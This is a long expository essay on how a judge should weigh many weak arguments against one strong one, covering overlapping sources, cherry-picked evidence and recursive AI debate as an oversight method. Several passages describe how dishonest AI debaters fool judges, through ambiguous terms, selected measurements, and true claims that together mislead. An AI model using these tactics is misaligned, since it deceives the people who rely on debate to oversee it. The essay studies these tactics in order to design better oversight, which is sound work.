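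Pollock also rejected multiplying probabilities along a chain of reasoning. A hundred independent premises, each 99% likely to be true, have only a 37% chance of all being true, yet an engineer will still use a hundred measurements to work out the size of a girder. He concluded that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, so a chain of five links at 90% would keep a strength of 90% instead of falling to 59%. But a safety margin also explains the engineer's confidence, because it lets the girder tolerate several measurements that are slightly off. If one false premise would ruin the conclusion, 37% is the correct figure.

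In *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, Verheij (1995) had already answered an earlier version of Pollock's view. He held that arguments do accrue, and let groups of arguments defeat other groups. By 2001 Pollock had conceded that in some cases several objections can together defeat an argument that none of them could defeat alone, but he still denied that supporting arguments combine. This is awkward because a debater's weak objections could sometimes add up, while the opponent's weak supporting arguments never could.

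Prakken (2005), in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, accepted accrual but set conditions that any account of it should meet. One is that a combination can be weaker than its parts. Heat is a reason not to go jogging, and so is rain, but some runners may find the two together less unpleasant than either alone. Something similar could happen in the battery case if two laboratories each reported that the additive extends cell life by 14.37%. Either report alone would support A, but such exact agreement suggests that one laboratory copied the other, or that somebody invented both figures.

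Nair gives a more extreme example. John and Bill dislike each other and avoid going to the same parties. Learning that John will attend a party is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will be there, and so is learning that Bill will attend. But if both will attend, that belief is false. Each fact has a likelihood ratio above 1, but the ratio for the pair is zero. A judge who multiplied the separate ratios would become more confident in a claim that the two facts together disprove.

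Prakken also requires that a combination replace its parts. A runner who decides that heat and rain together are a poor excuse not to run cannot then cite the rain alone as if it were not hot. Likewise, if the judge decides that the two matching laboratory reports are suspicious, A should not be able to restore its case by citing only one of them.

Prakken's remaining condition is that the combination must exclude flawed arguments. In one of his examples, four witnesses say that something happened and two say that it did not. Two of the four, Andy and Derek, turn out to have conferred, and one of the two opposing witnesses has lied in earlier testimony. Removing these three leaves two witnesses against one, and the one may still be more credible than the other two together. Prakken then supposes that the two remaining witnesses on the larger side, who spoke independently, confirm what Andy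 and Derek said. Their support may be a reason to readmit Andy and Derek's testimony, although it may still add less than independent testimony would.

The judge should therefore test each argument for flaws before combining those that remain, though weakness alone is not a flaw.

### Four to eight weak arguments

In 2013, participants on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, debated how much people should rely on weak arguments in practice. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, reported usually looking for one relatively strong argument on each important question and repeatedly changing position as new evidence came in. Other people's views seemed to hold up better, and Sinick came to think this was because they relied on many weak arguments. In Sinick's view, about four to eight independent weak arguments could justify confidence in a subtle judgement.

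Sinick's main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises people's expected earnings. The six arguments for it included that graduates in such subjects earn more on average, that many well-paid jobs in finance and software need quantitative skills, and that a demanding degree signals intelligence to employers. Each had an obvious reply. For instance, the graduates might have earned more anyway, and employers have other ways to judge intelligence. Sinick was still about 90% confident in the claim.

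Part of the case for this figure was that the six arguments were unlikely to all fail. If the reply to each argument had an independent 50% chance of succeeding, all six replies would succeed only about 1.5% of the time. Sinick acknowledged that some of the replies overlapped. A more serious problem is that this calculation is appropriate when the arguments are separate routes to the claim, so that one surviving argument is enough. If three of Sinick's arguments survived with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, they would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to only 77%.

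The 90% figure is easier to defend as the combined result of several weak arguments. Starting from even odds, four independent arguments with a ratio of 1.5 give a probability of 84%, six give 92% and eight give 96%. But this assumes there is nothing substantial on the other side. Against B's repeat test, the first seven weak arguments would not bring the judge back to even odds.

Critics objected that people can produce weak arguments for almost any position, especially one they already favour, and can easily overlook weak arguments against it. It is much harder to make a bad argument rigorous. Others pointed out that arguments that seem separate may share a cause. For example, an investor might like a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, the plan looks good and impressive people are joining, but a bubble could explain all four.

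One commenter considered a spectator who hears only the arguments that two debaters choose to present. If both sides can find dozens of weak arguments but strong ones are rare, we should expect a side that has a strong argument to use it, so the spectator may do well to focus on the strongest arguments. An AI debate judge is in much the same position, so this objection applies more strongly to AI debate than to Sinick's advice, which was about how people should investigate a question for themselves.

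Another commenter thought that both approaches had their uses and that probability theory favoured neither. The arithmetic is right, since a likelihood ratio of 20 has the same effect on the odds whether it comes from one argument or from several independent ones. The better approach depends on the mistakes the judge tends to make. The commenter suspected that LessWrong's readers, many of them used to mathematics and philosophy, relied too much on single strong arguments.

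Sinick later clarified that people should list the weak arguments on both sides and weigh them together, rather than choose a position and then collect arguments for it. On important questions, they should also ask opponents for arguments. Sinick accepted that selection and overlap were serious weaknesses, and recommended using both approaches together. The exchange also produced a suggestion to limit selection by working out four to eight independent predictions of what the world would look like if the claim were true, and then checking them. Failed predictions count against the claim, and somebody who only collects supporting arguments may never come across them.

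The forum did not settle the question. In a later discussion there, *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a participant reports having concluded that one strong argument beats many weak ones. *Evidence Manipulation and Legal Admissible Evidence* suggests that courts avoid simply multiplying probabilities because simple Bayesian reasoning is very easy to exploit by manipulating the evidence, and that weak evidence may be the easiest kind to manipulate. This objection matters more in a debate than in private research because the debaters gain by changing the judge's mind. It supports checking A's arguments more strictly and assigning them smaller ratios, but it does not show that the judge should give them no weight.

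### When one argument settles the matter

Some arguments are decisive no matter how many weaker ones oppose them. If a debater claims that every cell treated with the additive lasts at least 1,000 cycles, one treated cell that fails after 400 refutes the claim, even if a thousand others reached 1,000. The failure would be impossible if the claim were true, so its likelihood ratio against the claim is infinite, and no product of finite ratios can outweigh it.

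B's repeat test is not a counterexample in this sense, because the agent reported that the additive extends cell life, and a careful laboratory would sometimes miss a real gain. If the agent had claimed that every competent test shows a gain, the same result would have refuted it. The judge therefore needs to settle the exact wording of the claim before deciding whether any one argument can end the debate. A debater may try to replace a modest claim with a sweeping one that is easier to refute.

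A failed step in a proof is similarly decisive, but only about whether that proof is valid. If one of a hundred steps does not follow, the other ninety-nine cannot make up for it. Another proof may still establish the theorem.

Prakken makes a related point about deductive arguments, which guarantee their conclusions if their premises are true. He thinks it makes no sense to accumulate them, since each is sufficient alone. In his example, one witness saw a suspect in an Amsterdam park at 9:00, and another saw him at the city's central station at 10:30. Each sighting implies that he was in Amsterdam that morning, so on Prakken's account the two do not accrue for that conclusion. But witnesses can be wrong. If each sighting has an independent 70% chance of being correct, there is a 91% chance that at least one is. A second valid deduction can therefore still help when the premises are uncertain.

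The same caution applies to counterexamples. Suppose a skilled debater could always produce a convincing counterexample to a false claim, but could also produce a convincing fake for 5% of true claims. For a judge who cannot check it, the counterexample has a likelihood ratio of only 20, the same as B's repeat test, and enough independent weak arguments could outweigh it. Once the judge has confirmed that the counterexample is genuine, no number of weak arguments can outweigh it. An argument that would be decisive if correct is therefore usually the best one to check first.

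People often quote a remark attributed to Einstein in favour of the single decisive argument. In 1931, *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein* attacked the theory of relativity, and Einstein is supposed to have replied that if he had been wrong, one author would have been enough. This is correct about decisive refutations. One author who found a real contradiction in the theory could have refuted it without the other ninety-nine, and a hundred objections that all rest on misunderstandings are no evidence against it.

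The remark is false as a general rule, though. A hundred independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, have a combined ratio of about 130, as much as A's twelve arguments. Some errors can be detected only by combining many small discrepancies.

The remark is more persuasive as a comment on what the hundred authors left out. Someone who has a decisive refutation will normally present it, so a long list without one suggests that the critics had none. How much this counts against them depends on whether a decisive refutation would have been available if they were right. A single reliable measurement could contradict relativity's exact predictions, but a modest gain in battery life may be real without any one experiment that proves it. The lack of a decisive argument should therefore count less heavily against A than it did against Einstein's critics.

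## Correcting for shared sources and one-sided selection

Multiplying A's twelve likelihood ratios gave the battery judge odds of 6.5 to 1 for the report, assuming the arguments were independent. Suppose the judge then learns that nine of the arguments are observations of a single batch of treated cells. If that batch happened to be unusually good, all nine could have favoured A even if the additive does nothing.

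In the extreme case, the quality of the batch settles all nine observations, so they come out in A's favour together or not at all. The chance of seeing all nine is then the same as the chance of seeing any one of them, which is 60% if the additive works and 40% if it does not. Together they have a ratio of 1.5, instead of the 38 that the judge would get by multiplying nine ratios of 1.5. A has four independent arguments left, one from the batch and three from elsewhere:

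1.5⁴ ÷ 20 ≈ 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25

The odds are now about 4 to 1 against the report, which gives it a probability of 20% instead of 87%. The probability fell only because the judge stopped counting the same evidence nine times. B has added nothing, and everything A said may be true.

### The effective number of arguments

Counting the nine observations as one often gives them too little weight, so the judge needs a figure between one and nine. A good batch might explain why the cells held more charge without fully explaining why they ran cooler, in which case the second observation would add some evidence beyond the first.

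Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. For n sources, that number is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always err together.

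The formula comes from calculating the precision of an average. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance, a standard measure of random error, by n. If the errors are correlated, the shared part does not cancel out, and the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n times that of a single measurement. The effective number is the reciprocal of that fraction.

Twelve arguments with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 12 ÷ 4.3, or about 2.8, independent arguments. The judge can use this number in place of twelve when multiplying the ratios. A's combined ratio is then 1.5 to the power of 2.8, or about 3.1, and B wins easily. The table shows how the result depends on the correlation.

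| Correlation between any two of A's arguments | Effective number | Odds after B's repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6.5 to 1 for the report |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 1.2 to 1 for |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 2 to 1 against |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 6 to 1 against |
| 1 | 1 | 13 to 1 against |

The verdict changes at a correlation of just under 0.06, which is too small for a judge to detect by reading a debate. A cannot make up for a larger correlation by adding more arguments of the same kind. As the list grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r, so at a correlation of 0.3 a thousand arguments are worth about 3.3 independent ones.

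The formula assumes that the arguments are equally strong, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the evidence behaves like measurements with normally distributed (bell-curve) errors. Arguments in a debate seldom fit all three assumptions. The second fails in the battery case, because nine arguments share a batch and the other three share nothing. If the nine are perfectly correlated, the average correlation over all pairs is 0.55, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.7 instead of the correct value of four.

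The judge should therefore group the arguments by source and apply the formula only within each group. At a correlation of 0.5, the nine batch arguments count as 1.8 independent ones. Adding the other three gives A the equivalent of 4.8 independent arguments, and the odds favor B by about 3 to 1. B wins unless the correlation within the batch is below about 0.13, so the judge needs only a rough estimate of the correlation to reach a verdict.

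The assumption about normal errors matters less, at least in one case where the exact answer is known. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. When three reports from one source agree and their correlation is 0.3, they are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.27, and the formula gives 1.36. The formula slightly overstates the value of repeated reports, but it is much closer than counting all three in full.

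The same formula applies to a panel of judges' votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families, including the since-replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A second method that does not assume equal correlations gave almost the same number. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A developer worried that one AI judge will miss the overlap in A's arguments therefore gains little by adding eight similar judges.

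### Two criminal trials

Prosecutors have presented juries with very small probabilities that depended on an unproven assumption that the pieces of evidence were independent. In 1964, somebody knocked Juanita Brooks down in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She and another witness described a young woman with blonde hair. The other witness said the woman wore a ponytail and left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted this description, but Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver.

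To strengthen the identification, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain how to multiply the chances of independent events. The prosecutor suggested a probability for each of six characteristics, such as 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car and 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache. Multiplied, these gave a chance of 1 in 12 million that a random couple would match. The jury convicted both defendants.

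Malcolm appealed, and a majority of the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six figures, and none that the characteristics were independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying the probability of a beard by the probability of a moustache largely counts the same fact twice. If every bearded man had a moustache, correcting this one overlap would change the result from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3 million.

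The court added that even a correct figure of 1 in 12 million would not have been the chance that the couple were innocent. If about 12 million couples could have been in the area, and at least one of them matched the description, there was a 41% chance that another did too.

The overlap was harder to see in the English case of Sally Clark. A jury convicted her of murdering her two baby sons, who had died separately. The trial's statistics addressed the alternative that both had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death. A medical expert cited a study's estimate that the chance of one such death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two.

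The Royal Statistical Society (2001) responded that this figure had "no statistical basis". Squaring is valid only if cot deaths occur independently within a family, but unknown genetic or environmental causes could make a second death much more likely after a first. The society's president, Peter Green, added in his *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) that the error was almost certainly to the defendant's disadvantage. A rough estimate published by Plus, a mathematics magazine, puts the chance of a double cot death at about 1 in 130,000, more than 500 times the figure given at the trial. It uses a higher rate for a first death, 1 in 1,303, but most of the difference comes from its 1 in 100 chance of a second death after a first.

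Squaring assumes that the deaths are independent, so it isn't a neutral choice when nobody knows how far they are connected. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, prepared for Clark's appeal, calls independence "a very extreme and a priori unreasonable position" to adopt without justification. Similarly, in a debate, A should have to support the claim that its arguments are independent, rather than have them count as independent until B proves that they overlap, because independence is the assumption most favourable to A.

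Dawid also shows why the judge needs a ratio rather than just one small probability. Squaring the rate at which babies are murdered gives a probability of about 1 in 2 billion for two murders in a family. By the reasoning used against Clark, that figure would rule out murder. Two deaths in one family are rare whatever the cause, so the jury needed to compare how probable they were under each explanation.

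### How well people notice overlap

The jurors in these trials faced unfamiliar mathematics, but people also miss overlap in ordinary reading. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one article on each side.

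The group with four experts agreed with the optimistic view 15 points more than the third group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The group with one repeated expert agreed 13 points more, so hearing from the same expert four times was almost as persuasive as hearing from four experts. Participants were good at picking out which sources they had read, so inattention does not explain this result.

A partly rational explanation is that when four journalists choose the same expert, that expert may be especially good. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with essays by students, who were less able to judge a source's quality, and the gap between the two kinds of agreement was only 1 point. In another version, they first asked people which kind was more believable. Half chose the articles with separate sources, but even they did not rate the two kinds significantly differently after reading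 them. That comparison had only about 40 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

People did much better when the articles concerned a bear on a school campus. Readers were 19 points less confident when all the reports came from one student than when they came from several. People may notice a shared source more easily when four reports repeat one sighting than when four economic arguments rest on one forecast, and the battery arguments are more like the economic ones.

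Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured the mistake more exactly by paying people to estimate an unknown number. Four computers each produced an independent estimate, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these estimates. The other group saw 12 and then three averages, each combining 12 with one of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). This second group knew how the figures were calculated and could have worked out the original estimates. If they averaged the four figures they saw, they would answer 9.88 instead of 7.75, because every figure includes the first estimate.

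The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten tasks, the overlap shifted answers significantly in the expected direction. It also cost each person in the second group about €2.70, almost half of what people typically earned for accuracy. Tripling the rewards made people work longer but did not reduce the bias. Most people either corrected for the overlap almost completely or hardly at all.

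The size of the effect varies. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means ignoring the overlap, Enke and Zimmermann's appendix gives a median of 0.68 for the main experiment, but 0.24 for a version with no time limit on the instructions. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that participants ignored the overlap almost completely. Their participants also gave too little weight to combined information about what other people had done, so people do not always overrate a crowd.

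The most useful result for debate is that people neglect overlap more when there are more messages. When Enke and Zimmermann reduced the problem to two computers and two messages, the bias disappeared, although one of the messages was already the correct answer. When they kept the two computers but sent four messages built from the same two estimates, people neglected the overlap significantly more, even though the calculation was no harder. A longer list can therefore make repetition harder to notice. The bias shrank when they gave people some tasks with overlap and some without, and told them to watch for the difference. This suggests that a judge who sees A's arguments grouped by source will do better than one who sees them numbered from one to twelve.

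### Looking for the shared source

Since people can correct for overlap once they notice it, the judge should look for it deliberately. A few questions cover most cases:

- Which cells, instruments, people and records does each argument depend on?
- If the additive did nothing, what would explain this result, and would the same explanation account for any of the others?
- Did the people behind one result know about another before they reported their own?
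- Which arguments would A still use if the batch turned out to be unusual?

The second question matters most because it tests the kind of independence that multiplying requires. It can also show that arguments that seem related are nearly independent. For example, two laboratories that use the same brand of instrument can still provide nearly independent results if the instrument rarely fails.

The judge can ask A the last question directly. If A answers that only three arguments would survive, the judge has identified the group of nine without examining each one. If A claims that all twelve would survive, B can attack that specific claim.

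AI judges need this kind of care too, because a debater can label its evidence as independent without showing that it is. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the text confirms that the source is genuine. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) warns that people could exploit such sensitivities by describing sources misleadingly.

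Telling a judge to count each source only once can also make its estimates worse. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports from two sources, along with everything needed to calculate the correct probability, and told them to use only the earliest report from each source. In one set of 744 cases, reports from the same source had independent errors, so all six were informative. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in every case and were further from the correct probability than without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse on these cases, but it improved when the reports from each source were exact copies. The judge should therefore give A's nine arguments less weight the more they share, and count them as one argument only if they share everything that matters.

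### Arguments chosen from a larger set

Even twelve independent arguments can mislead the judge if A chose them from a larger set. Suppose the agent made 30 measurements, each on a different batch, so their errors are independent. Each measurement has a 60% chance of favouring the additive if it works and a 40% chance if it does nothing. A favourable result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the additive working, and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 1.5 against.

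If the additive does nothing, about 12 of the 30 measurements will still favour it and 18 will not. The full record then gives

1.5¹² ÷ 1.5¹⁸ = 1 ÷ 1.5⁶ ≈ 1 ÷ 11

or about 11 to 1 against the additive. A shows the judge the 12 favourable measurements and does not mention the others. A judge who multiplies the ratios will reach odds of 130 to 1 for the additive, although each measurement is real and none overlaps with another.

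The judge should ask how likely it is that A could have produced such a list, rather than treat the 12 measurements as a random sample. Suppose A can present exactly 12 measurements and will always choose favourable ones if there are enough. The chance that at least 12 of the 30 are favourable is about 99% if the additive works and 57% if it does nothing. The likelihood ratio for the whole list is therefore 0.99 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.7, which makes it only slightly stronger evidence than a single measurement chosen at random.

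If the judge knows that there were 30 measurements and that A has shown every favourable one, the judge can infer that the other 18 are unfavourable and work out the odds of 11 to 1 against without seeing them. It is therefore worth asking A how many measurements it could have cited.

Selection can also happen before the debate begins. In the Clark case, the Royal Statistical Society objected that the study had used the same data to choose the family characteristics and to calculate the death rate for families that had them, which can bias the result. The battery agent might have tried several definitions of cell life and reported only those that made the additive look best. Even a debater who cited everything in the agent's report would then be presenting selected results.

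B's single strong argument needs the same check. Suppose five outside laboratories repeated the test and B cites one that found no gain. If the additive works, each laboratory has a 4% chance of finding no gain, so the chance that at least one of the five does is about 18%. If the additive does nothing, at least one will almost certainly find no gain. If the judge knows only that B could find such a laboratory, the judge should use a ratio of about 5.4 instead of 20, which would roughly cancel A's four independent arguments. If the other four laboratories had all found a gain, the five tests together would strongly support the additive.

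### What an opponent can repair

An opponent with access to the same record can correct much of this selection. If A cites the 12 favourable measurements and B cites the 18 unfavourable ones, the judge sees all 30 and can reach the correct odds of 11 to 1 against. This works even if both debaters are partisan, because each has a reason to supply what the other leaves out. A judge who heard only from A would have to find the missing measurements without help.

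This repair fails if the debaters lack room to show everything. Suppose each may cite ten measurements. If the additive does nothing, A typically has 12 favourable measurements to choose from and B has 18 unfavourable ones. If the additive works, A typically has 18 and B has 12. The judge sees ten on each side in both cases, because of the length limit, so the equal lists are almost no evidence about the additive. In the first case, B would do better to say in one sentence that 18 of the 30 measurements were unfavourable, and point to the full record. A can challenge the total if it is wrong, and the judge can check one number instead of weighing twenty measurements.

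B also cannot correct a selection it does not know about. Clark won her second appeal in 2003 mainly because the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that one of her sons might have died naturally. Her side had medical experts at the trial, but they could not raise results they had never seen. In the battery case, B needs the agent's complete log, including abandoned measurements and failed runs, not just the report A is defending. If A refuses to provide a log that it has, the judge has reason to suspect that the missing results are unfavourable.

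Even when both sides have the log, some evidence may stay out of the debate because nobody made the measurement that would settle the question, or because both debaters overlook the same flaw. Shared oversights are more likely when the debaters are similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the correlation is substantially higher for models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer. If A and B are copies of one model and neither raises the possibility that the batch was unusual, the judge will hear nine arguments that depend on that batch and no objection to any of them.

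## Deciding the debate on a single contested claim

To correct for overlap and selection, the battery judge has to estimate correlations and adjust a dozen ratios, which is a lot to do in ten minutes. AI debate was meant to avoid most of this weighing through recursion. The debaters take one disputed sub-claim of an argument, then one disputed sub-claim of that, and continue until they reach a disagreement small enough to judge. Whoever wins that last disagreement wins the debate.

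*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to check which version the program uses, without reading the rest of the code.

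Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal strictly required debaters to follow one line of argument. In the holiday debate, Bob answered Alice's suggestion of Alaska with Bali. If Alice had then switched to Hawaii, Bob would have won, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This would hold even if Hawaii were the best choice of all, because the rule is meant to train Alice to open with her best answer.

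They also show how a short debate can settle a question with a huge number of parts. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and after twenty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

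The PSPACE result generalises this example. If an opponent may reply to a proposed solution, the judge can decide whether any solution survives every objection, and each further turn adds another layer of objection and answer. Every extra round of the prime debate doubles the range it can cover, so a fairly short debate can settle questions that would take the judge more than a lifetime to work through alone.

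This result only shows what a judge could check if the debaters already knew the answers. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says it is tempting to conclude that people could supervise models that solve such problems, and argues that oversight research should centre on what models can learn.

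Counting primes also suits recursion unusually well because the counts for the two halves add up to the total. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. They suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases.

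Independent arguments combine by addition if the judge uses logarithms. A could claim that its twelve arguments score 0.58 each, for a total of 7.0, against 4.3 for B's repeat test. B could then dispute any single score. But if nine of the arguments depend on one batch of cells, the scores can't simply be added, even if each is correct on its own, so B would have to dispute how A combined them.

### The rules published in 2020

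After their physics debates, Barnes and colleagues published a full set of rules built around recursion. A round works as follows:

1. Both debaters state their arguments at the same time, each with two to four supporting claims.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's claims, or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater either concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
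4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round, in which one side defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. When the debate reaches a fixed limit on rounds, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides the final round. Its winner wins everything.

In the final round, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. The judge may read earlier rounds to understand the terms, but not to reconsider those rounds. The team had not settled how to choose among several challenged objections, so they let the dishonest debater choose during their tests as a precaution.

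In one worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. They next debate the primes up to 10, where the dishonest debater counts five and the honest one counts four. In the last round, the dishonest debater claims that two numbers between 5 and 10 are prime, and the judge can see that only 7 is.

The dishonest debater could have defended the false claim by saying that "between" includes 5, which would give two primes, 5 and 7. The rules therefore let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent, saved when it made the statement, that has not seen the rest of the debate. In the example, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5 and includes 10, which makes the claim false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the step from the partial counts to the total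 instead.

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination because debaters had exploited such ambiguity. In a debate about a melting iceberg containing an air bubble, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one claim and the ice plus the air in another. Each claim was true under its own definition, but together they supported the conclusion only if the judge missed the switch.

Under these rules, A would have to group its twelve arguments in the battery debate under two to four claims. One might be that the treated cells outlasted the untreated ones in the agent's own tests. B objects that the agent charged the treated cells more gently. A responds by citing the charger's log, which shows equal currents. B replies that the log covers only the first 100 cycles. The judge opens the log, checks where it ends and names the winner, without considering the similar additive, the temperature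 readings or even the outside laboratory's repeat test.

### Looking for a lie

Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater should therefore lose if the judge finds compelling evidence that they lied or misled, and the judge can treat any claim both debaters agree on as true. The team thought that weighing the overall strength of each side's arguments could be much harder than detecting a lie.

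Barnes explained the difficulty in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). Someone listening to two physicists discuss an unfamiliar problem, each saying the other has made a mistake, cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into. Paying closer attention does not help, because the listener doesn't know the physics. The physicists know which mistake is real, so the rules let them choose where to look and leave the judge a small question at the end. In the battery case, a judge who could not say whether the similar additive deserves a ratio of 1.5 or 1.2 can still read the last line of a log.

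The assumption that one debater is honest will often be false, especially early in training, when both sides may argue badly or lie. Barnes and colleagues replied that the assumption only has to produce the right incentive. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, it is the best strategy, no matter how the judge would rule between two liars. They conceded that this might not be enough for training. If judges reward only complete honesty, a model that lies slightly less than before gets no credit and may never learn to be honest.

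Debate can also create useful incentives in training without giving a reliable verdict on any one question. Barnes told Filan that a single transcript should not necessarily convince the judge, because it supports the winning answer only if the losing side played well. A developer who trains a model on thousands of debates can tolerate some wrong verdicts, but someone deciding whether to manufacture the battery additive cannot treat B's win in a dispute about a charger's log as an answer.

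Judges in more recent work do not always have to look for lies. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, judges had to decide solely whether the solver's original answer was correct, so a false remark in defense of a correct answer was not supposed to matter. But they also had to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. That strictness makes sense for a proof, because its conclusion depends on every step.

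### One false claim among twelve

The instruction to look for a lie treats every argument as though it were a link in a chain. Suppose B proves that one of A's twelve arguments is false, and the other eleven are sound and independent. A judge who weighs the evidence removes the false one:

1.5¹¹ ÷ 20 ≈ 86 ÷ 20 ≈ 4.3

The odds fall from 6.5:1 to about 4.3:1, and A still wins with a probability of 81%. A judge who decides the debate on the contested claim alone gives the win to B.

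The risk grows with the number of arguments. If A is honest but each of its twelve arguments has an independent 5% chance of containing a factual mistake, there is a 54% chance that none of them contains one. A would lose almost half its debates to an opponent who found every mistake. Even with a 1% chance of a mistake per argument, A would lose about one debate in nine. B makes only one argument, so its opponent has fewer places to look for mistakes, though these include the five conditions behind the repeat test.

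Deciding the debate on a single contested claim deters A from making dubious arguments. When the judge weighs all the evidence, adding another dubious argument rarely hurts A, because the worst outcome is that the judge ignores it. When one exposed falsehood can lose the debate, an argument with a 10% chance of exposure cuts A's chance of surviving the debate by a tenth, so A has reason to leave it out. The rule also protects B from flooding, because even if B only has room for three paragraphs and cannot answer twelve arguments, it can show that one of them is false.

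A judge who catches a lie can also reasonably give less weight to the rest of a case that depends on the liar's word. If A invented one measurement and the judge has no way to check the other eleven, the ratio for each of those should move much closer to 1. Discarding all twelve may then be close to the result of careful weighing. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish misleading statements even when this left the original question unanswered. They also thought judges might find it unintuitive that a flaw in one argument could be enough to decide the debate when the opponent gave several. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the convincing one.

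The judge is sometimes right to overlook a mistake. If A misread one temperature by accident and the other eleven arguments rest on records that anyone can check, the mistake gives little reason to doubt them. Giving B the win would then punish A for offering more evidence. In training, it would teach A to leave out true but uncertain evidence, so a conclusion that depends on many small observations might never get a proper defence.

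The injustice comes partly from how A states its case. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses "aggregator" for the rule, agreed at the start, that turns the answers to the sub-questions into an answer to the main question. One example is a classic debate strategy in which the original claim follows if every supporting claim is correct. Another is counting a claim as true if most published papers in an area support it. One false claim can defeat an argument of the first type, but it can change a majority result only when the count is close.

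A could also rely on a count. Eight independent arguments, each with a ratio of 1.5, are enough to outweigh B's repeat test, so A could claim that at least eight of its twelve are sound, and B would need to show that at least five are not. They could settle this by recursion, as in the prime debate. A states how many of the first six and of the last six are sound, B says which number is too high, and they divide that group again. Within four rounds they reach one argument that A has counted as sound and B says is not. If A's counts were honest, A can defend that argument, and the unsound arguments it left out of its counts don't affect the result.

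This solution works only if the debaters know which arguments are sound and the arguments are independent and roughly equal in strength. It also takes more rounds as the evidence grows. Irving and colleagues point out that even averaging a large dataset requires a debate whose length grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Twelve arguments take up to four rounds of splitting, and a thousand measurements take about ten.

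### Repairing the rules

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes several ways dishonest debaters had defeated recursion, and rule changes that addressed them. The tactic most relevant to many weak arguments is making true claims that add up to a false impression. If all twelve of A's observations are accurate but nine come from an unusually good batch, B cannot win by challenging any one of them. The same problem arises if A chose the twelve best-looking of thirty measurements.

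Their remedy was a debate about the inference. Every argument comes with the additional question of whether the claims in that round, if true, favour the answer they are supposed to support. B can make this question the topic of the next round and argue that A has counted one batch nine times. The debate might then narrow to whether the cells in two of the observations have the same batch number, which the judge can check. Recursion reduces the amount of weighing this way, but if the debaters agree about the batch and disagree only about whether its correlation is 0.1 or 0.5, the judge still has to weigh their arguments.

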